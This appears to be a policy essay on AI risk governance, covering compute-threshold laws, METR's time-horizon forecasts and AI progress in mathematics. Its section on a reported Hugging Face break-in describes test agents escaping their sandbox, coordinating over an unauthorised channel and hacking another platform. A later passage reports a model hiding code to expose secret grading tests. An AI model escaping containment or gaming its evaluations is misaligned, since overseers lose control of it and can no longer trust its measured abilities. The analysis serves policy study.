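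### Using the time before a capability spreads

A company's safeguards cover only its own models, even if it keeps every promise. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, starts from this limit in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She points out that reaching a new level of capability takes an enormous computing cluster the first time, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. Often the same capability runs on a good home computer a couple of years later, and nobody can enforce a filter there.

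Trying to block access permanently would therefore require increasing surveillance while becoming less effective. Governments have had some success in controlling nuclear weapons because they require enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* also observes. AI capabilities don't depend on a comparable resource that stays scarce.

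Toner proposes treating the first appearance of a dangerous capability in a frontier model as a signal for society to prepare. The time until the capability spreads is an "adaptation buffer". For biology, preparation could include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks sooner and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that such adaptation should complement restrictions on AI itself. Most of these measures would also help against a natural epidemic, so spending on them would not be wasted if the AI danger proved exaggerated.

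Safeguards like Anthropic's are still useful in this scheme because they keep most people from getting the capability during the buffer period. Their benefit is temporary and depends on what governments do with that time.

The buffer solves the timing problem only for protection that can be put in place quickly. Suppose a capability takes two years to spread after a frontier model first has it. A government that can stockpile masks in eighteen months can wait until then to start. But a vaccine programme that takes five years has to begin three years before any model has the capability, based on a trend. Toner allows for this by starting the buffer once there is a clear forecast, and thought in 2025 that it had already started for AI that helps novices make known pathogens. On that view, governments should have started preparing before the laboratory trial, and a weak result for the 2025 models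 was no reason to stop.

Toner does not promise that the buffer will be long enough. Someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation more dangerous, or several threats may arrive at once. She also limits the proposal to misuse by people. If an AI system itself escaped control, the first frontier model with the capability could do the damage, leaving no buffer.

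## Laws triggered by training compute

A company can test a model for a dangerous capability only once the model exists, and outsiders largely have to trust the result. Legislators wanted a trigger that officials could check earlier and for themselves, so from 2023 they chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

An Nvidia A100, a chip many laboratories used at the time, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A training run of 10^25 operations would keep 4,000 of these chips busy for three months, even at full speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives several reasons for regulating by training compute. Developers plan such expensive runs carefully, so before they start they know roughly how much compute a model will take. The company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the model's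 design or data. More compute has also meant more capable models, which make smaller errors in predicting text and tend to do better on other tasks. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chip time costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
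| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | tell the government about training plans, security and safety tests | revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 and a cost above $100 million | write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire auditors | vetoed September 2024 |
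| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | publish safety policies, report serious incidents | in force since January 2026 |

President Trump revoked the American order shortly before the release of the first model known to have exceeded its threshold of 10^26 operations. That model was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

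### How many models cross a fixed line

Epoch AI expected the compute used in the largest training run to keep growing 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold every eighteen months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that developers would release about 15 models a year with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute, and about half as many with at least a third. That is roughly 15 new models a year for each factor of ten in compute.

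These two figures are enough to estimate how many models a fixed threshold will cover. One year after the largest run crosses the line, it is 0.66 factors of ten above it, and after t years it is 0.66t above. Developers are then releasing new models above the line at a rate of 15 × 0.66t, or about 10t a year. Adding these up from the start gives:

**models above the line after t years ≈ 5t²**

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 crossed 10^25 FLOP in March 2023. The table compares the formula with the median forecasts from Kumar and Manning's much more detailed model.

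| Models released so far | End of 2024 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, formula | 16 | 72 | 168 |
| Above 10^25, detailed forecast | 23 | 77 | 165 |
| Above 10^26, formula | 0 | 17 | 75 |
| Above 10^26, detailed forecast | 0 | 24 | 81 |

The number of models quadruples when the time doubles, so an office staffed for the first few will soon be overwhelmed. The forecasts are uncertain, with a 90% range of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and they include models that are not offered in Europe. But even the low end is more than four times the 2024 figure.

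Regulators could instead cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest. Kumar and Manning expect this rule to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But a model that can help someone build a weapon would no longer be covered once a rival trained one with more than ten times as much compute, even though it would be just as dangerous.

The European Commission can also raise the threshold without new legislation. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission had still not committed to a revision by April 2026, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). A higher threshold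 would be easy to justify if testing had shown that models just above 10^25 pose little risk. The growing number of models is a weaker reason, because the Commission could instead lighten the duties or hire more staff.

### More capability from less compute

Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, published the best-known critique of compute thresholds in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

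Better algorithms are one cause. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by two thirds each year, which is close to published estimates for language models. A capability that took 10^25 operations to train in 2023 would take 3.7 × 10^23 in 2026, one twenty-seventh as much. A fixed threshold would then cover more and more models that are ordinary by current standards, and miss smaller models with abilities that once required compute above the threshold. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which passes on much of the ability for a fraction of the compute.

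Models can also gain ability after training, by working through a problem at length or trying it many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a model trained with 10^24 operations might in this way match one that needed 10^26 to answer in a single attempt. It surveys the existing thresholds and finds that none of them counts this run-time compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a measure that does:

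**score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(run-time compute)**

With equal weights a and b, a model trained with a hundredth of another model's compute gets the same score if it uses a hundred times as much compute at run time. This score probably tracks capability better, but it loses the main advantage of the simpler measure because nobody knows before training how long customers will let a model think, and the same model would have a different score for each customer.

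Even training compute has become harder to define. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, because later adjustments typically added about 1% to the compute used. The following year, xAI said it had used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that follows the main run, on a scale comparable to the main run. The EU's guidance and SB 53 both count the later stages, which now looks like the better choice.

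Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude guide to risk, but they reply to Hooker that the threshold should only be used as a first filter to select models for examination. The safeguards each model needs should then depend on what the examination finds. European law already takes this approach to websites, requiring those with at least 45 million monthly users to assess risks.

Suppose 100 models cross the compute threshold and five of them are dangerous. Testing a model costs 1, safeguarding it costs 20, and safeguarding a dangerous model prevents a loss of 300. Safeguarding all 100 would cost 2,000 and prevent losses of 1,500. Testing all 100 and safeguarding only the five dangerous ones would cost 200 and prevent the same losses. Even if the tests were so poor that 35 harmless models also failed, the total cost would be 900, which is still less than the losses prevented.

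This answers the complaint that the compute threshold covers too many models, but it does not help with dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody examines. Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* partly addresses this gap by letting the Commission designate a smaller model as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, but someone still has to notice the model first.

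### California's two laws

SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, would have barred developers from releasing a model above its compute threshold if the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules.

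Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted any law to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

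Newsom was therefore asking for better evidence about the trend, not for proof of harm. Some members of Congress who opposed the bill demanded more, objecting in a letter quoted by Casper and colleagues that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. A law meant to prevent such an event could never meet that standard in time. Newsom's point about small models supports adding a way to cover them, as the EU did, but it is a weak reason to leave large models unregulated.

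A year later Newsom signed SB 53, another Wiener bill, which relies mainly on disclosure and does not forbid the release of any model. All developers above the compute threshold must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

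### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when agents running on these models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents used stolen passwords or keys and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. About 700 agents that should have had no contact with one another took part, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they coordinated through a message board OpenAI had not authorised. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI was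 scoring the test.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face called, days later. It also alleges that OpenAI had removed safeguards from the models it was testing and had missed or ignored earlier signs that agents were escaping. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory faces this problem, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

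The state sued under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to any business regardless of how much compute it uses. SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when the break-in happened, but its definition of a critical incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, and a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The break-in caused far less harm than that. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A company could have argued in good faith that it did not have to report many of the earlier escapes.

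### Would SB 1047 have prevented it?

The vetoed bill would almost certainly have covered the models OpenAI was testing, since they were more advanced than those on the market and leading models passed 10^26 training operations in 2025. Newsom's worry about small models was therefore irrelevant here. Regulating systems by how people use them, as he preferred, would have helped less than the bill because nobody had yet used these models outside testing.

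Even so, the bill's strictest rule would not have stopped the test. It banned the public release and most internal use of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but exempted training and reasonable evaluation. The duty to be able to shut a model down would also have achieved little while OpenAI did not know anything was wrong.

The bill's less dramatic provisions were the most likely to help. From January 2026, an independent auditor would have had to check each year whether the developer was following its own safety plan, and might have noticed the weak isolation or poor monitoring. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, including cases of a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. That definition was broader than SB 53's because it didn't require anyone to have been hurt. If OpenAI had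 reported some escapes before July, the state could have asked questions before the break-in.

This depends on how many of the 80 incidents came earlier, whether OpenAI noticed them, and whether it would have judged them serious enough to report. SB 1047 would probably not have prevented the break-in, but it would have had a better chance than SB 53, the law that replaced it. California could get most of that benefit now by widening SB 53's definition of an incident, without banning anything.

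### Europe postpones its high-risk rules

The EU AI Act also has rules that depend on how a system is used, much as Newsom wanted. They cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls critical infrastructure, and require documentation, human oversight and robustness, among other things. Most of the rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and the rest a year later, according to a Council of the EU proposal. According to a later Council document, the European Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 to amend the Act. The amendment moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists two new prohibitions and new enforcement powers for the EU's AI Office alongside the delay.

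The Commission had proposed the delay because the technical standards describing how to comply were late, and some countries had not yet appointed regulators. Enforcing the rules on schedule would have made companies pay for compliance without knowing what it required. But people whom a hiring program rejects unfairly in 2027 will have less protection than legislators had promised. The Commission first proposed the Act in April 2021, so the main high-risk rules will take effect more than six and a half years later. If the compute used in the largest training run grew 4.6-fold a year, it would increase about 26,000 times over that period.

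The delay does not affect the duties tied to training compute. Those duties took effect sooner partly because the Act left much of the detail to a code of practice, which experts drafted in about a year.

### What to do while the evidence is thin

The veto was part of a wider dispute over how legislators should handle the evidence dilemma. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, and sixteen colleagues argued in 2024 that policies that commit a government heavily should meet a high standard of evidence. In 2025 Bommasani and a larger group proposed that policy should also speed up the production of evidence. Governments would encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, track harms after release, and protect independent researchers from legal threats. Researchers need that protection because testing a model often requires bypassing its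 safeguards, which the companies' terms of service forbid.

Casper and colleagues suspect that calls for more evidence can be a delaying tactic. They criticise the 2024 article for setting milestones too vague for anyone to tell when governments have met them. They also criticise it for not disclosing that five of its authors had ties to companies that regulation might affect. Such ties are a reason to check the article's argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

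Their more useful contribution is to separate limits on what developers may do from procedural rules, such as requirements to register a model or document its risks. Ignorance can justify postponing a ban, which may prove misguided, but not postponing registration or documentation, because these are how a government learns more. They argue that if a compute threshold triggers only paperwork, the worst outcome is that some companies fill in forms unnecessarily. They are too quick to call this burden negligible, given how fast the number of covered models grows, but it is small compared with the harm of wrongly banning a model.

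The two groups largely agree on these duties, and the Hugging Face case supports both groups. OpenAI held the best evidence about escaping agents, and California complains that the company answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents. Legislators would not have received that evidence by waiting unless someone had a duty to report it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, object to restricting AI on the basis of forecasts because they think a probability of AI catastrophe means nothing without past cases to check it against. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend resilience, or strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. They favour incident reporting, whistleblower protection, better defences against hacking and wide access to AI for defenders. They fear that keeping powerful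 models in a few hands would create single points of failure and concentrate power.

Their policy still requires some forecasting. A hospital deciding whether to replace its old computers this year or in five years must estimate how soon AI agents will be able to break into them. But a mistaken forecast does less damage here, because better security also protects the hospital against human criminals. The break-in at Hugging Face, which relied on stolen credentials and an unknown flaw, was the kind of attack these measures address.

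Relying on resilience also affects who pays for protection. The California complaint argues that businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves against AI companies' unsafe experiments. This is persuasive for a test inside one laboratory, because the company could have prevented the harm by isolating its agents properly, probably for far less than it would cost to secure every server they might attack. It is less persuasive once similar models are available to anyone, because server owners then have to defend themselves regardless of who should pay.

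## The time-horizon trend: what an AI capability curve can tell a planner

A hospital estimating when AI agents will be able to break into its old computers needs a measure of what agents can do now and how quickly they are improving. Training compute measures only what goes into a model. In March 2025, METR proposed measuring capability by time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will complete it. This is probably because agents usually have the knowledge for each step but have trouble carrying out many steps in sequence.

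### From human hours to a curve

METR pays software engineers and other specialists to do timed tasks, such as writing a function or training a small classifier. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so if one engineer takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks in the version of the task set that METR introduced in January 2026. For 29% of them, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead. The tasks range in length from about a second to more than 20 hours.

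Each model then attempts each task, typically eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's results, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks towards zero on long ones:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)**

Here t is the human time for the task, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

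**80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)**

If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours, and the model has a 30% chance of completing a 48-hour task. These numbers are close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours, and the model usually finishes them much faster. It does not mean people can hand over every shorter task, because some jobs are worth automating only at 98% reliability or more, as Thomas Kwa, one of the inventors of the measure, points out in a note for METR. The success rate a planner should use depends on the danger. An employer needs an agent that rarely fails, but a criminal who can try a break-in repeatedly may need only one success. With an agent that succeeds one time in ten, twenty independent attempts give the criminal an 88% chance of getting in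 at least once.

### Five doublings to a working month

To get a trend, METR plots the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same height, and draws a straight line through them. If the horizon doubles every D months, then:

**horizon after m months = horizon today × 2^(m/D)**

The method calculates each model's horizon without using its release date, so it doesn't force the points onto a straight line. The horizon was about four minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

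In March 2025 METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that the pace might have sped up in 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and found a doubling time of about four months for models released since 2024. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, analyzed the new data separately and estimated 4.3 months, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1. METR published another update in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that the doubling time was now 3.6 months.

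Suppose a danger arises once AI models can complete software tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours, with a 50% success rate. The horizon was five hours in November 2025, so it has to double about five times to reach that level. Suppose also that protection against the danger takes 24 months to put in place, and that work on it starts in November 2025.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Months from 5 to 167 hours | Protection with a 24-month lead time |
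|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | 7 months | 35 | 11 months to spare |
| Greenblatt, for 2024 | 6.1 months | 31 | 7 months to spare |
| Greenblatt, for 2025 | 4.4 months | 22 | 2 months late |
| Moss, early 2026 | 4.3 months | 22 | 2 months late |
| METR, January 2026 | 4 months | 20 | 4 months late |
| METR, November 2026, as reported | 3.6 months | 18 | 6 months late |

The protection is ready in time only if the doubling time is longer than about 4.7 months, which is within Moss's range. So even a planner who had read all the statistics available in early 2026 could not have been certain whether the work would finish in time.

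If the planner had waited six months for better data, they would still have had five months to spare at the slow rate, but would have been ten months late at the fast one. If the two rates seemed equally likely, waiting would have added an average of three months without protection. That would have been worthwhile only if the planner had a good chance of learning, within those six months, that the protection was unnecessary.

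### How much the errors matter

The human times are the weakest part of the measurement. Alex Barry, in another note for METR, estimates that 80% of the experts' guesses fall within a factor of four of the true length. The guesses matter most for long tasks, since by Barry's count people had timed only about five of the 30 longest. The times also depend on whom METR hired. Top engineers at an AI company would have worked faster than the professionals it chose, so every task and every horizon would have looked shorter.

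The statistical methods also introduce errors. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had raised the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Barry also found that occasional failures on easy tasks can distort the whole curve. When he changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its performance had improved. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length.

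Yet most of these errors have little effect on when the trend reaches a threshold. ErnestScribbler's pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts the date by five months if the horizon doubles every four months. Changing the doubling time from seven months to four shifts the date by fifteen months.

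This defence fails if the errors grow with task length, because they then change the slope of the trend. Kwa reports a colleague's worry that METR may have consistently overestimated or underestimated the length of its long tasks, and therefore misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger engineers on the harder tasks, which would also affect the slope.

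Nguyen and Fithian also found that, for AI models, a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult than one that takes two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the time a person needs. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A planner should give little weight to how fast models progressed through the easy range. However, Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and the leading models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so the easy range does not explain the later doublings.

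### Tests and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly involve software, whereas most month-long jobs involve other people, changing instructions and knowledge of what happened last year. Kwa asks what a three-year horizon would mean, since no task in the collection includes a conversation with a manager. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to read a computer screen visually than for software tasks.

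AI companies also train hardest on tasks that a program can grade automatically, and METR's tasks are of this kind. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, and many of those were hacking puzzles and machine-learning exercises that the companies were openly targeting. Solving one or two more would noticeably raise a model's horizon. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration across several measures around the time the first reasoning models were released in 2024, but cautioned that it may not extend to work that is hard to check.

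Direct evidence of a gap was available in November 2026. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own research work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

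If the gap between tests and real work stays constant, it only delays the date. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every four months, real work would reach a given horizon 20 months after the tests. The planner would then be 16 months early instead of four months late. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If the gap keeps widening, the planner can't use the test trend to predict when real work will reach a given horizon.

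Some dangers resemble METR's tests. An agent that breaks into a server doesn't have to deal with a manager or office politics, and it can check whether it got in. The tasks are a reasonable guide to that danger, and the forecast is more relevant because companies train models on hacking problems. For the replacement of a research team or a government department, the planner should use evidence from real work and expect a later date.

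### Faster, slower or steady

Even perfect measurements of the past leave open the shape of future growth. Moss fitted four kinds of curve to METR's data, and all four fitted about equally well. The table gives the dates at which each reaches one-month tasks. (They are later than the dates in the worked example because Moss seems to count a month as about 720 clock hours instead of 167 working hours.)

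| Shape of growth | 50% success | 95% range | 80% success on a random task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 | October 2030 |
| Accelerating, power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 | June 2029 |
| Accelerating, quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 | January 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | – | almost never |

Kwa replied that results from older models, back to GPT-2 in 2019, better fit steady doubling or a slight acceleration. Moss added the older data and found that the four curves still fitted almost equally well. The data therefore don't show which curve is right, but a planner may not need to know. The steady and quadratic curves reach one-month tasks ten months apart and 125-year tasks 31 months apart, so the choice between them matters less for nearer thresholds. It also matters less to someone who needs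 only six months to act, because they can wait to see which curve the next models follow. Someone who needs 24 months has to commit before the curves separate.

Small changes in the doubling time add up to a large effect. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, five doublings take 16 months instead of 20. The horizon would become infinite after 40 months, because 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + ... = 4/0.1 = 40. If each doubling takes 10% longer instead, five take 24 months, and the protection in the worked example would be ready just in time.

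There are two main reasons to expect acceleration. The first, which Kwa notes, is that an AI able to do everything people can do could do tasks of any length, so if such an AI is possible, the horizon must eventually grow faster than any exponential. But in one well-known forecasting model, changing a single assumption about this acceleration moves the arrival of fully automated programming from 2028 to 2050. The second reason is that AI now speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this effect inside one company. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, if this effect compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

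Early in 2026, some observers expected progress to slow and the doubling time to lengthen back to seven months by the end of the year. Companies had gained a lot by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, but they could no longer expand it so quickly once it took up a large share of their computing. The figure reported in November suggests that the doubling time had not returned to seven months, so a planner who relied on this forecast would have started too late.

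### A forecast overtaken within weeks

Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report put transformative AI around 2050, now works at METR. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of it being below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being above about 40. Extending the seven-month trend from Opus 4.5 gave about 18 hours, and she raised her estimate because progress seemed to be speeding up.

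METR then estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, did not take this estimate literally and paid more attention to the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. The model had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, though the results had flaws and the instructions were unusually precise. In March she raised her guess for the time horizon at the end of the year to more than 100 hours.

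According to Faisal, the leading models could do tasks about one working week long by November. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is rough, but Cotra's first forecast of 24 hours was evidently too low and her second of 100 hours was probably too high. The first gave too much weight to the old, slower trend, and the second exceeded what the new trend implied. Doubling Opus 4.5's five hours every four months gives 40 hours after a year, about a working week, so extending the recent trend mechanically would have been more accurate than either forecast. However, one success in one year is weak support for relying on that method.

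Cotra also doubted that the horizon would keep its meaning. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but they can split a month-long project into parts and work on them at the same time. If most long projects are bundles of shorter ones, agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any size, with some dividing up the work and others carrying it out. She thinks this will only partly work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole. Still, going from a week to a month may be much easier than going from an hour to a day, and the danger could arrive before the measured horizon reaches 167 hours.

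### When the measure fails near the threshold

None of the tasks METR used in early 2026 was longer than 30 hours, so they could not show a model reaching 167 hours, a working month. Once a model solves nearly every task in a collection, the results show that its horizon is long but put almost no upper limit on it. For Opus 4.6, the 95% range was 5.3 to 66 hours. At four months per doubling, that put a working-month horizon 5 to 20 months away. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) acknowledged that even the expanded collection was nearly exhausted.

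Cheating made time-horizon estimates less reliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tried in the same setup. In one case, it hid code in its trial answers to reveal the secret tests that would grade them. The estimated horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), concluded that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of these, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the designs clearly useful. Models also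 did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses are a reason to expect dangers that depend on judgement to arrive later, but they offer little reassurance about hacking.

A planner can avoid much of this trouble by choosing, in advance, a starting point that the tests can still measure. The protection has to begin when the horizon reaches

**starting horizon = dangerous horizon / 2^(lead time / doubling time)**

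If the danger arises at a horizon of 167 hours, the safeguard takes 24 months to build and the horizon doubles every four months, work has to start when the horizon reaches 167/2⁶, or 2.6 hours, a length METR could measure well in 2025. If the horizon doubles every seven months, work has to start at about 15 hours, which was already near the limit of what METR could measure. An if-then commitment with its tripwire at 167 hours would have been useless, because the company's tests could not have detected that capability, and even if they had, the safeguard would have taken another two years.

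A planner who has missed the starting point, or whose measure no longer works, should extrapolate from the last reliable reading at the fastest rate that the evidence makes reasonably likely. If the measure stopped working because models pass nearly all of its tasks, that is evidence of progress, so the missing reading is not a reason to delay. The planner should still use the cost-loss rule to decide whether to act.

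The planner should also write down which observations would justify slowing the work, to avoid the Air Force's mistake over Soviet missiles. One would be that the best models still fail most week-long tasks a year after the trend implies they should succeed.

Better measurement is also fairly cheap. If three engineers attempted each of 30 month-long tasks at $100 an hour, measuring how long people take would cost about $1.5 million. The work would take at least a month, during which the horizon might grow by a fifth, so METR or someone else has to commission the tasks well before models can do them. Trials on real work, like Epoch AI's, and reports of incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face provide evidence that doesn't depend on timed tasks.

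The planner can also shorten the lead time, which is usually easier to control than the doubling time. If early design work and purchasing cut the lead time from 24 months to 16, the starting horizon at a four-month doubling time rises from 2.6 hours to about 10. In the worked example, the protection would then be ready four months early instead of four months late.

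## Mathematics in 2026: when forecasts were too slow

Planners could debate METR's curve, but in 2024 the universities, journals and funders that support mathematics had no such curve for open problems. The typical AI researcher at the time expected AI to need another thirty years to solve a famous open problem, and AI solved one in less than two years.

### From school contests to the Riemann hypothesis

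In July 2025, AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Fortune (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude a year later to resolve the Jacobian conjecture, posed in 1939, and that others had verified the result by the next morning. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluids always describe a smooth flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

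On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 and settle special cases of another 27%. It estimates, very roughly, that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total is $1,000 to $11,000 per result, much less than a young researcher's yearly salary.

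On 20 November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. The work took about six weeks, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A month earlier Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had guessed that people and AI would solve it together around 2050.

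Within a few months AI, or people relying heavily on it, had solved dozens of open problems, which djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, considers unprecedented in the history of science. An older estimate shows how far this departs from the past. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half of them were still open a century after someone proposed them. At that rate, the number of solutions to expect in half a year from the 4,000 problems OpenAI tried is

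**4,000 × (1 − 2^(−0.5/100)) ≈ 14**

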